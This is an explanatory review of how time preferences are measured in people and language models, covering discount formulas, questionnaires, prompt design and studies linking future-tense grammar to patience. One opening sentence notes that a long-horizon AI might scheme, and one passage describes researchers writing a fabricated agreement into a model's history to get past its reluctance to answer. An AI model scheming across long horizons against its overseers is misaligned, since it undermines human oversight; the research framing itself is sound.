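# How prompts, framing and language change the time preferences measured in language models

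## How time preferences are measured in people and in language models

A time preference is how much weight a person or model gives an outcome depending on when it arrives. Someone who takes $20 today over $30 next week gives the later money less weight than someone who waits for it. Economists and psychologists have measured time preferences for decades, usually by asking people to choose between sums of money paid at different times. Researchers now ask the same questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' answers change with the language of the question, the currency, the character assigned in the prompt and the form of the reply. A model could have a stable preference that these details disturb, or each prompt could lead it to answer as a different imagined person. Whether we can tell these explanations apart depends on how the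 preferences are measured.

Measuring time preferences in language models has practical uses. People ask models what to do with their money, and *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests a case in which a user is offered one sum now or another later and wants to know which to take. Market researchers would like to use models in place of survey respondents, and Goli and Singh (2023) examine this use in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* Measurement also bears on safety, where one question is whether a trained system weighs consequences beyond its current task. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) point out that a myopic system poses different risks from one capable of scheming across long horizons.

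### From choices to a discount rate

The standard question offers a choice between a smaller-sooner option and a larger-later option. Science of Behavior Change's *Multiple Price List* (2017) gives the version that Coller and Williams introduced in 1999, which asks whether a person prefers $100 today or $100 plus $x tomorrow. A person who takes the money today has a discount rate above x% a day, while one who waits has a rate of x% or less.

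One choice gives only a bound on how much someone discounts a delayed reward, so the researcher needs a series of choices. Suppose someone turns down $12 tomorrow in favour of $10 today, but accepts $13 tomorrow. At some delayed amount between $12 and $13, they would be equally likely to take either option, and that amount paired with $10 today is their indifference point. Their discount factor, the fraction of its amount that a delayed reward is worth now, is then between 10/13 and 10/12, or roughly 0.77 and 0.83, for a delay of one day.

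A discount function extends such points to other delays. The exponential function, standard in economics since Paul Samuelson's work of 1937, is

value = amount / (1 + δ)^t

where t is the delay in years and δ the annual discount rate. With δ = 2, or 200%, a dollar one year away is worth 33 cents now, and a dollar two years away 11 cents. Every further year takes away the same proportion. In their review of the human literature, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, explain why economists like this form: a chooser who discounts exponentially makes the same trade-off between two future dates whenever the question comes up.

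Psychologists more often use the hyperbolic function,

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

with the delay usually in days. A higher k means less patience. Value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so the chooser can change sides as time passes. Take k = 0.013 and a choice between $50 now and $100 in 100 days. The $100 is worth about $43 today, and the chooser takes the $50. Push both payments back by a year and the values become about $9 and $14, and the same chooser waits. According to *How to measure time preferences*, an experimental comparison of three methods, the hyperbola often fits human choices somewhat better, although the two models' results are often highly correlated. Mitra and Srivastava (2025), in *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices*, also list a quasi-hyperbolic form, which multiplies every reward that is not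 immediate by a constant penalty and then discounts exponentially.

Published results for language models use both units, and converting between them takes some care. The human control group that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use as a benchmark had a k of about 0.013 per day. Over 365 days the denominator is 1 + 0.013 × 365 = 5.745, so a reward one year away is worth 1/5.745, or about 17%, of its amount. An exponential discounter would need an annual rate of about 475% (δ = 4.745) to value it the same way. Several language models scored k = 0.0016 on the same questionnaire, which gives a denominator of 1.584. At that k, a reward one year away is worth about 63% of its amount, equivalent to an annual rate of about 58%.

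This arithmetic holds only for a delay of exactly one year, because no single δ corresponds to a given k. At 30 days, k = 0.013 reduces a reward to 72% of its amount, and a 28% loss every 30 days compounds to an annual rate of about 5,400%. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* reports that the questionnaire behind these scores asks only about delays of 7 to 186 days, so the one-year figure is an extrapolation that assumes the hyperbola keeps its shape. There is reason to doubt this. Goli and Singh, whose own horizons ran to three years, cite Danish experiments over similar horizons that found people's annual rates to be 25% to 28%. This wide gap between two human benchmarks is one reason published comparisons of models with people disagree.

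Choosers also waver near the indifference point, and a random-choice model allows for this. In the version that Goli and Singh use, S and L are the present values of the sooner and the later option, and

P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

The parameter μ measures noise in the choices. Suppose the options are 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 tokens in thirteen months, with δ = 2. The sooner option is then worth 1.5 times as much as the later one. The chooser takes it 60% of the time with μ = 1 and about 84% of the time with μ = 0.25. The probability of choosing the more valuable option approaches 100% as μ approaches zero, and 50% as μ grows. To estimate δ and μ, the researcher searches for the pair of values that makes the observed choices most probable, by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities.

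Taking logarithms of the odds shows where the two numbers come from. With r₁ and r₂ as the two rewards and d as the gap between them in months,

ln[P(sooner)/P(later)] = (1/μ) × [ln(r₁/r₂) + (d/12) × ln(1 + δ)]

How strongly choices respond to the ratio of the rewards determines μ, and the extra reward needed to offset an extra month of delay determines δ. If choices do not respond to the rewards, the data cannot give a meaningful δ. Goli and Singh found this problem with GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model. Its share of later choices stayed flat as the interest on offer rose from 5% to 200% a year, and they estimated discount rates only for its successor, GPT-4. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers newer models, including several that reason before they answer. For most of them, the fitted probability of waiting did not vary with delay and premium in the expected orderly way. A fitting routine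 will return a number for nearly any set of choices, so researchers should check that choices respond to the rewards before estimating δ.

The formula depends on assumptions about how value grows with the amount and how long the delay feels. Goli and Singh treat value as proportional to the number of tokens, so a chooser indifferent between 1,000 tokens now and 2,000 in a year has an annual rate of 100%. If each further token matters less and value grows with the square root of the amount, the same choice implies a rate of 41%. The hyperbolic function has a similar ambiguity because k and the delay enter only as a product. Mitra and Srivastava use this to argue that people who become less willing to wait after a financial shock may be experiencing the delay as longer, with no change in k. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using choices alone, in people or in models.

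### The instruments

Elicitation is the whole procedure researchers use to measure a preference, including the wording, the options, the answer format and the scoring. Cohen and colleagues surveyed 222 publications and found that more than 60% relied on choices between money earlier and money later. Much of that work uses the multiple price list, which shows an ordered series of these choices on one page, such as $10 today or $11 tomorrow, then $10 today or $12 tomorrow. A consistent respondent switches once from the earlier payment to the later one. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, say the format's main advantage is its transparency, and its disadvantages are that it gives only an interval for the preference and may be open to framing effects. A further concern with language models is that every row of the list is in the same prompt,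 and the model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it produces the later ones.

Researchers can instead present each pair alone in random order, or ask respondents to name the amount that would make them indifferent, which is called matching. These methods give different results even in people. Cohen and colleagues cite one experiment in which matching gave lower discount rates than separate choices, and another in which price lists gave higher rates than matching. A model whose measured discount rate changes with the format resembles human respondents in that respect.

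The 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues developed, is the instrument behind the k values above. Each item offers a smaller reward now or a larger one after a delay, and the amounts and the delay together fix the k at which a person would be indifferent:

k = (larger reward / smaller reward − 1) / delay

The items form nine groups of three, and the items within each group have nearly the same k. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* gives one group in which the choices are $19 now or $25 after 53 days, $40 now or $55 after 62 days, and $55 now or $75 after 61 days. Each pair implies a k of about 0.006. Because each group includes three sizes of reward, researchers can look for the magnitude effect, the finding that people discount large amounts less steeply than small ones.

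*Temporal discounting in major depressive disorder* gives a worked example of the scoring. A participant who chooses £14 today over £25 in 19 days has a discount rate, k, above 0.041. If the same participant chooses £35 in 13 days over £15 today, k is below 0.10. The score is the geometric mean of these two bounds, 0.064. Few people give answers to all 27 items that fit a single value of k, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues choose the candidate k that fits the most answers. PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)*, a standard protocol, also allows a logistic regression on the individual answers.

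The questionnaire is short and has a long record with human respondents, but its resolution is coarse. It tests nine levels of k between 0.00016 and 0.25, and any two choosers who switch between the same two levels can receive the same score. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured 0.0016 for a Gemini model, a Claude model and the open-weight Qwen3-8B, but the three could still differ within that interval. To measure more finely, the researchers also searched for each item's flip point, the dollar amount of the larger reward at which the model's answer changed. They kept the smaller reward and the delay fixed and adjusted the larger reward, halving the remaining range at each step, for up to 20 steps. If the model still took the money now when the later reward was 20 times as large, they recorded that the item had no boundary.

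Conjoint-style designs come from market research, where respondents choose repeatedly between products whose attributes vary according to a plan. Goli and Singh offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger amount 1 to 36 months after that, with interest of between 5% and 200% a year. Nine gaps and seven interest rates made 63 combinations, which they repeated in 22 languages. Because even the sooner option is a month away, any special preference for immediate money doesn't affect the comparison. The Qwen3 steering experiment used a similar grid for its advice question, crossing 8 ratios of later to immediate money with 12 delays and 8 scale factors, for 768 answers per condition. The scale factors multiply both sums, so the researchers can change the dollar amounts without changing their ratio.

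A grid shows the shape of the response, including failures that don't show in a single score, but its range limits how well it can measure high discount rates. The highest interest rate in Goli and Singh's grid was 200%, because the human studies they consulted had all found rates below 100%. A chooser with a true rate of 400% would refuse nearly every later payment, and the estimate would depend on the few it accepted.

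### Putting the questions to a model

A person remembers the previous question, but a language model accessed through an API has only the text the researcher sends, which can include earlier conversation. Goli and Singh started a new conversation for every choice so that no answer could influence the next.

The researchers also had to get the model to answer. The opening prompt told it to assume that it was a survey participant paid in tokens and to reply with (1) or (2). Sometimes the model replied that, as an AI, it had no preferences. To avoid this, the researchers wrote an agreement to take part into the conversation history, as though the model had given it, and then asked the question. They describe the result as a sample of choices conditional on the model's agreeing to take part. Because the prompt assigned the model a role, the choices also reflect how it plays a survey participant.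 Rios-Sialer and colleagues also assigned a role when they used the Kirby questionnaire. Their default condition told the two Qwen3 models to answer as a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances. Neither study has a neutral setting in which the model answers as itself, and it is unclear what such a setting would be.

A model that always produced its most probable next word would give the same answer in every fresh conversation. The temperature setting controls how far it departs from this. Goli and Singh left it at the default of 1 and drew 100 answers per cell from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much. Ten answers give only a rough estimate for one cell, since a model that chooses an option 50% of the time will often show 30% or 70% in a sample that small. Goli and Singh estimated the discount rates by pooling the cells.

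Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead ran their Qwen3 models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, so each question has one repeatable answer. However, a model gives the same answer whether it favors that answer with a probability of 51% or 99%, and the indifference point becomes the amount at which the most probable answer changes. They warn that the models may behave differently under the sampling that ordinary users encounter.

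The order of the options also matters, because GPT models tend to favour whichever option comes first. Goli and Singh put the sooner option first in half of the trials and second in the other half. This balances the effect of order on the average, but it does not make the model less sensitive to order. A model that always took the first option would choose the later reward in exactly half of such trials and appear indifferent between the two rewards. To detect this, the researcher has to compare the model's choices for each pair of options in both orders.

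None of the models receives any money, so their choices are all hypothetical. In human research, Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that real payments systematically change the discount rates people show, though many of the comparisons involved only 20 to 40 subjects. A larger study of 449 people in rural Uganda also found no significant effect. But people could face a real version of the hypothetical choice, with their own bills and savings to consider. Because a model has no such real choice, the human evidence gives little support for using hypothetical payments with models.

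Even with real payments, it is unclear what questions about money measure. A person who can borrow and save freely should take whichever option is worth more at the market interest rate, regardless of when they want to spend the money. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between an immediate cheque and a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque then waited more than two weeks to cash it. Such questions directly measure only the return a person requires for waiting. Interpreting that return as patience requires further assumptions about when the person spends the money on consumption. A language model consumes nothing, so its answers can only be used to measure the required return.

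### Which changes in the question should matter

Invariance requires that a preference stay the same when only irrelevant features of the question change. A model that prefers $30 next week to $20 today should do so whichever option comes first, whether the labels are a and b or x and y, and whatever the name of the person asking. Rios-Sialer and colleagues included invariance in a test of 30 models, giving each 960 versions of an investment choice. They asked the same question in both orders and with both sets of labels, and counted how often the model chose the same option.

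Inflation, the risk of non-payment and deadlines may also reasonably change the answer. Inflation reduces what the later sum will buy. Cohen and colleagues report a panel of 1,194 people in the United States whose required returns rose by 35 percentage points between 1972 and 1974; the researchers who analysed it attributed the rise to inflation and household finances more than to any loss of patience. To control for the risk of non-payment, experimenters with human subjects try to make a payment next month as certain as a payment today. In the investment test, $20,000 arrives in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Only the first can help someone who needs the best result within two years, so a model that changed its answer on learning of that deadline would be reasoning correctly.

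It also matters whose money is at stake. In the Qwen3 steering experiment, the model advises a user, while in the conjoint study it chooses as a survey participant. A model could recommend waiting in the first case and take the early tokens in the second without contradicting itself, just as a financial adviser may be more careful with a client's savings than with their own.

Most prompts leave out facts relevant to the choice, and the model may fill them in. When Goli and Singh had GPT-4 explain its choices, risk and uncertainty took up a larger share of the explanations as the delay grew, although the question did not mention risk. Translating a prompt raises the same problem. Translation changes the grammar, which should not affect the value of money, but it also hints at where the respondent lives, and inflation and the reliability of payment vary by country. A difference in measured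 time preferences between two languages is a clear failure of invariance only if the prompt fixes those facts, for instance by stating that payment is certain and that prices will not change.

In the earlier example with δ = 2, increasing the noise parameter μ from 0.25 to 1 raises the share of later choices from about 16% to 40%. The discount rate is unchanged, but a researcher who compared only the shares would report a large gain in patience. Most models in these grids choose the sooner option most of the time, so any change of wording that only makes their answers more erratic will tend to look like greater patience, unless the analysis estimates δ and μ separately for each wording.

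## Future-tense grammar and patience in human speakers

In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, Keith Chen (2013) proposed that a language's grammar can by itself make its speakers less patient. Some languages require speakers to mark the future, usually with a verb ending or a word such as "will", while others let them use the present tense. His reasoning was that people who must separate the future from the present whenever they speak come to feel the future as more distant, and therefore save less.

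German speakers can use either the present tense or a future form to talk about the future. "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino" literally means "I go tomorrow to the cinema", while "Ich werde morgen ins Kino gehen" adds *werde*, the equivalent of the English "will". They often use the present tense. English speakers can sometimes do the same, as in "I'm going to the cinema tomorrow". The languages differ more in predictions. An English forecaster says that it will be windy on Wednesday, while a Finnish forecaster can use the present tense. Linguists class English, French and Spanish as languages with strong future-time reference (strong-FTR), and German, Finnish and Mandarin as weak-FTR. According to *Not When But Whether* (Robertson and Roberts, 2023), Chen used research by the linguist Östen Dahl and his colleagues to sort 129 languages into these two groups.

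Chen described two ways in which grammar could affect saving. First, it could make the future feel further away. At an annual discount rate of 200%, a dollar due in a year is worth 33 cents today, but only 28 cents if grammar makes the year feel like fourteen months. A researcher who assumes a twelve-month year will then record a rate of about 260%. Second, constantly marking the future might give people more exact beliefs about when a reward will come, which makes waiting less attractive because the discount function is curved. At the same 200% rate, a dollar equally likely to arrive after 6 months or 18 months is worth about 38 cents on average, compared with 33 cents for a dollar due in exactly a year.

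### Chen's comparisons

Much of the evidence came from the World Values Survey, in which people report what language they speak at home and whether their family saved money in the past year, just got by, or drew on savings or loans. Chen also compared national accounts and found that OECD countries with strong-FTR languages saved on average 4.75 percentage points less of their GDP than the others between 1985 and 2010.

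Countries differ in more than grammar, so Chen also compared families within the same country. He grouped respondents who matched on income, education, age, sex, marital status, number of children, religion and survey period, then looked for members of each group who spoke different languages at home. Chen writes in Language Log's *Whorfian Economics* that this scheme had 1.4 billion possible groups, and that even the largest data sets let him compare only about 25,000 families. These families lived in Belgium, Burkina Faso, Estonia, Ethiopia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Singapore and Switzerland. The link between language and saving had the same direction and a similar size in all eight countries.

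Chen estimated that speakers of weak-FTR languages were 31% more likely to have saved in a given year and had accumulated 39% more wealth by retirement. They also smoked less, practised safer sex and were less often obese. These differences could reflect a general effect of language on how people treat the future, or a cultural difference that happens to follow the same language boundaries. Chen controlled for one such difference, whether respondents considered saving an important value. Those who did were more likely to save, but the link between language and saving stayed the same.

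Linguists objected to Chen's classification of languages. In *Does the Language You Speak Determine How Much Money You Save?* (The World, 2013), John McWhorter says that Chen put Russian in the wrong category, and that such mistakes are likely in surveys of so many languages. Robertson and Roberts raise a different problem, which is that future markers also express how certain the speaker is that something will happen (modality). A language could therefore affect saving by making later rewards seem less certain, without changing how far away they feel.

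### Related languages are not independent cases

A correlation across languages can also arise by inheritance. Suppose a community is thrifty by custom and its language lacks an obligatory future tense. Over the centuries it splits into ten communities that keep both traits. A survey would then find ten weak-FTR languages with thrifty speakers, although the two traits came together only once, perhaps by accident. Neighbours who borrow words and customs from each other create the same kind of misleading correlation. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and Chen's original analysis was open to it because it treated languages as independent.

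Chen then joined two of the sceptics to test his own result. Roberts, Winters and Chen, in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), fitted a mixed-effects model to the individual survey answers. With W equal to 1 for a speaker of a weak-FTR language and 0 otherwise, its form is

ln[P(saves)/P(does not save)] = a + a_family + a_country + a_area + (b + b_family + b_country + b_area) × W

The a terms allow people in some language families, countries and linguistic areas to save more than people in others, regardless of grammar. The b terms allow the effect of grammar to vary across these groups. The overall effect, b, therefore has to appear fairly consistently across families and regions, and thousands of extra respondents from one region cannot establish it.

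In the survey waves that Chen had used, the coefficient for future-tense grammar (b) was 0.41, which multiplies the odds of saving by about 1.5. Including grammar in the model did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.10). When a new wave from 2010 to 2014 brought the total to about 190,000 respondents, b fell to 0.26, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and the p-value rose to 0.28. The estimate for having a job, which certainly ought to affect saving, rose with the added data.

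| Survey waves included | Effect of a weak-FTR language (b) | Effect of employment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 3–4 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 3–5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 3–6 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The link between grammar and saving depends heavily on whether the model lets the effect of grammar vary by country and area. The link is highly significant without that variation (p = 0.0002), but the model fits the data better with it. The estimates also suggest that the overall correlation comes mainly from Europe and the Indo-European languages. In most countries, all the surveyed languages fell into the same grammatical category. When Roberts and colleagues restricted the model to countries with both kinds of language, grammar did not significantly predict saving. This result bears directly on Chen's comparisons within countries, which had seemed to be his best protection against confounding by cultural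 differences.

The correlation did survive six of the nine methods Roberts and colleagues tried. It held in Chen's matched comparisons after they added controls for language family. They also drew samples in which every language came from a different family, and speakers of strong-FTR languages saved less in 99% of them. Of 192 other linguistic features they tested in place of future tense, only two predicted saving better, so a link this strong would rarely arise by chance. But the correlation did not hold when they tested each language family separately, where the samples were small and one trend was opposite to Chen's prediction. They consider the mixed-effects model the most suitable test, because it uses individual answers and controls for shared history and geography together. They did not conclude that Chen's theory was false, and they recommended experiments over further surveys of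 this kind.

### Language borders and bilingual speakers

Comparing two language groups in the same town removes many of the differences between countries. *Language group differences in time preferences* (Sutter, Angerer and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Merano, in northern Italy, in which 1,154 primary school children made real choices between sooner and later rewards. German-speaking children were about 16 percentage points more likely to wait than Italian-speaking children.

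Herz, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Time Preferences Across Language Groups*, ran a more detailed experiment in Murten, a Swiss town where French and German speakers share schools, sports clubs, festivals and a labour market. They tested 496 pupils aged 12 to 17 with real payments. In one price list, pupils chose between an amount from 9 to 20 Swiss francs today and 20 francs in four weeks. A second list moved both dates back by four weeks. A pupil who is indifferent between 15 francs today and 20 in four weeks, but between 17.50 francs in four weeks and 20 in eight, has a four-week discount factor of 17.5/20, or 0.875. The same pupil has a present-bias factor of 15/17.5, or about 0.86, which the quasi-hyperbolic model applies as a further discount to any reward that is not immediate.

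The two lists allow a sharper test of Chen's idea. French uses the future tense for both tomorrow's rain and the next day's (*il pleuvra*), while German can use the present for both (*es regnet*). Neither language uses tense to distinguish between two future dates, so if tense makes French speakers impatient, the gap between the groups should appear mainly when one payment is due today. The results roughly fit this prediction. When pupils chose between 16 francs today and 20 in four weeks, 41% in French classes took the earlier money, compared with 22% in German classes. When both payments were moved four weeks later, the 19-point gap shrank to 9 points.

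A 9-point gap is still large for a comparison in which grammar treats both dates alike. Some forms of hyperbolic discounting could explain it, but so could an ordinary cultural difference in patience. The statistical support is also uneven. In Herz and colleagues' preregistered analysis, the differences became significant only after they controlled for the pupils' backgrounds, and the striking percentages come from comparisons they added later.

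In another of these later analyses, Herz and colleagues tested whether the difference followed the pupils' native language or the language of their classes, which was also the language of the experiment. The gap was smaller when they grouped pupils by native language than by class language, and bilingual pupils in French classes were more present-biased than bilingual pupils in German classes. A preference formed by years of speaking French at home should instead follow the native language. Herz and colleagues read this as a sign that the language in use at the moment of choice matters. But pupils were not randomly assigned to French or German classes, and being addressed in French may evoke French-speaking culture as well as French grammar.

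Random assignment addresses the first of these problems. Ayres, Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2022) recruited people fluent in two languages that encode time differently, across 12 language pairs, and randomly assigned them to make economic decisions about the future in one of their two languages. The published version, *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* (PNAS, 2023), reports that participants valued future events less when the language marked the present and future more distinctly. The study also links language to how distant the future feels, the first of Chen's two mechanisms. Pérez and Tavits had earlier found a similar pattern in a survey experiment on attitudes to an environmental issue, where bilinguals interviewed in Estonian were more future-oriented than those interviewed in Russian.

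These results are the strongest evidence that language has a causal effect, but they do not isolate grammar. Switching someone from Russian to Estonian changes every word in the question and all its associations, and it may also move the person from a first language to a second. University of Chicago's *All research* summarizes evidence that a foreign language dampens emotional reactions and reduces reliance on intuition, which could change choices about money regardless of the language's tenses. The statistics are also disputed. Paul Clist's 2025 comment on Ayres and colleagues describes "bad controls" as a common problem in tests of Chen's hypothesis. These are variables that the treatment may itself affect, so holding them constant can distort the estimated effect.

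### Changing only the tense

Researchers can isolate the effect of grammar by keeping the language fixed and varying the tense. This is easy in Mandarin, where speakers can include or omit a word for "will". In a laboratory experiment reported in *The effect of language on economic behavior* (2019), Josie Chen, He and Riyanto added or removed this word in descriptions of the rewards and found no support for the hypothesis. Angerer and colleagues tried the same with German instructions in Austria in 2021 and also found no effect. Both teams cautioned that changing a few words in one session might be too little to reproduce the effect of a lifetime of speaking a language.

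Keller, Kiss and Szakál (2024), in *Endogenous language use and patience*, therefore studied which tense people choose. Hungarian, like German, allows either the present or the future tense for future events. Nearly 3,500 students in four samples made three choices between 10,000 forints now (about 25 euros) and a larger sum in two weeks, with each offer depending on the previous answer. The students then built sentences beginning "At the weekend", "In summer" and "In ten years" from a set of words that included present and future forms of the verbs. Either form made a correct sentence. If habitually using the present tense makes the future feel closer, the students who used it should have been more patient.

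Most of the estimated differences in the two-week discount factor were within 0.02 of zero. One sample of 211 economics and business students, the only one with real payments, showed a difference of 0.05 in the predicted direction for the "In summer" sentence. This was one of 84 regressions, and no association remained significant after Keller and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. In the largest sample, with 2,040 students, some estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

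The sentence task is new and may not capture how people normally speak. The share of students who put the weekend sentence in the present tense was 25% when it came first and 55% when it came last. A measure that changes this much with question order is probably noisy, which would weaken any real correlation with patience. Keller and colleagues compared the two groups to check for this and found no link with patience in either. All the participants also spoke Hungarian. Chen's claim is about languages in which everyone must use the future tense, and differences in personal style within one language might not have the same effect. Still, the result makes it harder to explain the laboratory findings by a weak manipulation alone.

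The human studies give good evidence that some neighbouring language groups differ in patience, and some evidence that bilinguals choose differently depending on the language of the question. They do not establish that the future tense causes either difference, which limits what comparing models with people can show. Goli and Singh, who found GPT models more patient in weak-FTR languages, compared whole languages, as Chen did. A model that is more patient in German than in French resembles the pupils in Murten, but the cause could be anything its training text associates with the two languages. Isolating the effect of grammar would require changing only the tense within one language, and human experiments that do this have so far found no reliable effect.

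## Prompt language and patience in language models

Goli and Singh tested Chen's hypothesis on two models of 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Frontiers* (Goli and Singh, 2024), reports that the models were more patient in weak-FTR languages and presents this as consistent with research on human speakers. That research gives little support for an effect of grammar itself, so the evidence for such an effect in the models has to come from their own answers.

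### The 22-language experiment

Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger, later payment set by one of the 63 combinations of delay and interest rate in the grid. Goli and Singh used tokens to avoid having a different currency for each language. For example, the model could choose 1,500 tokens in thirteen months at 50% interest, or 3,000 at 200%. The smallest later payment was 1,004 tokens for waiting one extra month, and the largest was 27,000 for waiting three extra years.

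The grid had 1,386 cells across the 22 languages, and GPT-3.5 made 138,600 choices. The researchers ran GPT-4 through the grid twice, with a tenth as many answers per cell, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. They followed Chen's classification, which labels ten of the languages weak-FTR: Danish, Estonian, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Mandarin, Norwegian and Swedish. The twelve strong-FTR languages were Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese.

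GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 16% of the time when it answered directly and 34.5% of the time after reasoning. Danish experiments found an annual discount rate of 25% to 28% in people. A person with that rate who always took the more valuable option would choose the later payment whenever the interest was 50% or more, which is 57% of the questions.

The 22% for GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret as patience, because the size of the later payment had no clear effect on the model's choices. Among questions with the same language and delay, adding 1,000 tokens to the later payment changed the probability of choosing it by about 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. To check whether GPT-3.5 could compare amounts at all, Goli and Singh offered it 1,000 tokens or a larger sum, between 1,041 and 7,376, in the same month. It chose the larger sum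 74% of the time, and somewhat more often when the difference was greater. They conclude that its preferences were lexicographic, meaning that it compared the dates first and the amounts mattered only when the dates were equal.

Much of what looks like patience in GPT-3.5 may be error. When both payments fell on the same date, the larger sum was the right answer, and GPT-3.5 missed it 26% of the time. A model that guessed on about half of these questions, and otherwise always took the larger sum, would do the same. If it guessed almost as often when the dates differed, and otherwise always took the earlier payment, it would choose the later one about 22% of the time without any willingness to wait. Guessing can't explain all of the later choices, though, because the length of the delay affected the answers. In the weak-FTR languages, the share of later choices fell from 31% for delays under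 a year to about 14% for longer ones.

### The future-tense gap

GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 23.2% of the time in weak-FTR languages and 20.4% in strong-FTR languages, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. The gap was 2.5 points for delays under a year and 3.3 points for longer ones, but these two gaps did not differ significantly.

Goli and Singh pooled GPT-4's answers within each group of languages and fitted one δ and one noise parameter to each pool. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for δ, converted into the present value of 1,000 tokens a year away using the formula 1,000/(1 + δ).

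| GPT-4 | δ, weak FTR | δ, strong FTR | Value of 1,000 tokens, weak FTR | Value of 1,000 tokens, strong FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.715–1.948 | 1.948–2.210 | 339–368 | 312–339 |
| Reasoned answer | 1.206–1.367 | 1.301–1.470 | 422–453 | 405–435 |

In the direct answers, 1,000 tokens a year away are worth about 353 tokens now in the weak-FTR languages and 325 in the strong-FTR languages, a difference of 28 tokens at the midpoints of the intervals. After reasoning, the difference is about 18 tokens, which is only about 1.7 times its standard error and short of the usual threshold for significance. Letting the model reason changed the value by 84 tokens or more in both groups, at least three times the difference between the groups. The Danish respondents would have valued the 1,000 tokens at about 780 to 800.

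The tokens could explain part of the gap between the model and human respondents, since most of the human studies used money. Goli and Singh repeated the English questions in US dollars and the Danish ones in kroner. GPT-4's δ was 1.188 for dollars (standard error 0.018) and 1.287 for kroner (0.114). Both figures are lower than the pooled estimates for tokens but still above the rates found in human studies, which were 0.04 to 0.3 for dollars and 0.25 to 0.28 for kroner. The model was slightly more patient in English, a strong-FTR language, than in Danish, a weak-FTR one, which is the opposite of what Chen's hypothesis predicts. However, the difference is smaller than its standard error, and the currency changed along with the grammar.

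### How much of the variation follows the tense

The 2.8-point gap between the two groups is small compared with the differences between individual languages. GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian, a range of 30.6 points. For GPT-4, the figures were 29% and 4.9%. Even if grammar causes the gap between the groups, other factors cause nearly all the remaining variation, and they could also cause the gap.

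Goli and Singh report a standard error of 0.7 points for the gap, which makes it highly significant. They calculated this error by clustering the answers by cell, which treats the 1,386 combinations of language, delay and interest as independent. But future-time reference varies only between languages. If GPT-3.5 chooses later payments unusually often in Malay, for any reason, it will tend to do so in all 63 Malay cells, and each will count as separate evidence about weak-FTR languages.

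Their regressions allow a rough estimate with the language as the unit. Adding a separate term for each language raises the share of variance explained by 4.2 percentage points, which implies that the languages' averages have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. With ten languages in one group and twelve in the other, the standard error of the gap is then

8.5 × √(1/10 + 1/12) ≈ 3.6 points

The gap of 2.8 points is smaller than this. Sorting 22 languages into two groups at random would often give a difference as large.

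Malay and Russian account for most of the gap between the two groups in GPT-3.5. Without Malay, the weak-FTR average falls from 23.2% to 21.6%, and the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. Russian lowers the strong-FTR average, and McWhorter says Chen misclassified it. Moving Russian to the weak-FTR group, while keeping Malay, gives both groups an average of 21.7%, so the whole GPT-3.5 result depends on how Russian is classified.

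There are fewer than 22 independent cases, because many of the languages are related. Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and German are all Germanic, Estonian and Finnish are close relatives, and Malay and Indonesian are closer still. Ten weak-FTR languages therefore come from about five families. Chen's original analysis had the same weakness. The confidence intervals for GPT-4 do not correct for it, because using a single δ and a single noise parameter for each pool treats lasting differences between its languages as random noise.

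The ranking of the languages also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 reasoned before answering. Goli and Singh expected reasoning to make some difference, as introspection does in people, but they call the disagreement between the two models' direct answers concerning for anyone who wants to elicit preferences this way. Grammar alone can't explain that disagreement, because the languages were the same for both models. Malay and Russian kept their places at the two ends of the ranking, which suggests that some influence of language carries over between models, though it need not involve tense.

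The timing of the payments makes a tense effect even less likely. The sooner payment was always a month away, so a language that marks the future would mark both options. Herz and colleagues found that the gap between French and German classes of Swiss pupils roughly halved when neither payment was due today. Grammar could still affect the models' answers if it had the effect of lengthening every delay by the same proportion. A tense effect would be more likely to appear in a design with one payment due today.

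### Prompt language in other decisions

No published study appears to have repeated the 22-language experiment on newer models. The closest later work on patience is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, in which eight models answered a survey on behalf of about 70,000 real participants from 74 countries. Each prompt gave the participant's location and personal details in the local language, and the prompts covered 42 languages in total. The models reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability across the survey's six preferences, but their country averages bore little resemblance to the real ones. Language, country and currency all changed together, so the results do not isolate the effect of language.

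Two studies from 2025 changed the language and kept more of the question fixed, although neither measured discounting. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as an assistant to a user who has arrived at an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting another 60 minutes. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asked each question five times, and estimated the refund at which the model would accept the offer half the time. They then translated the prompt.

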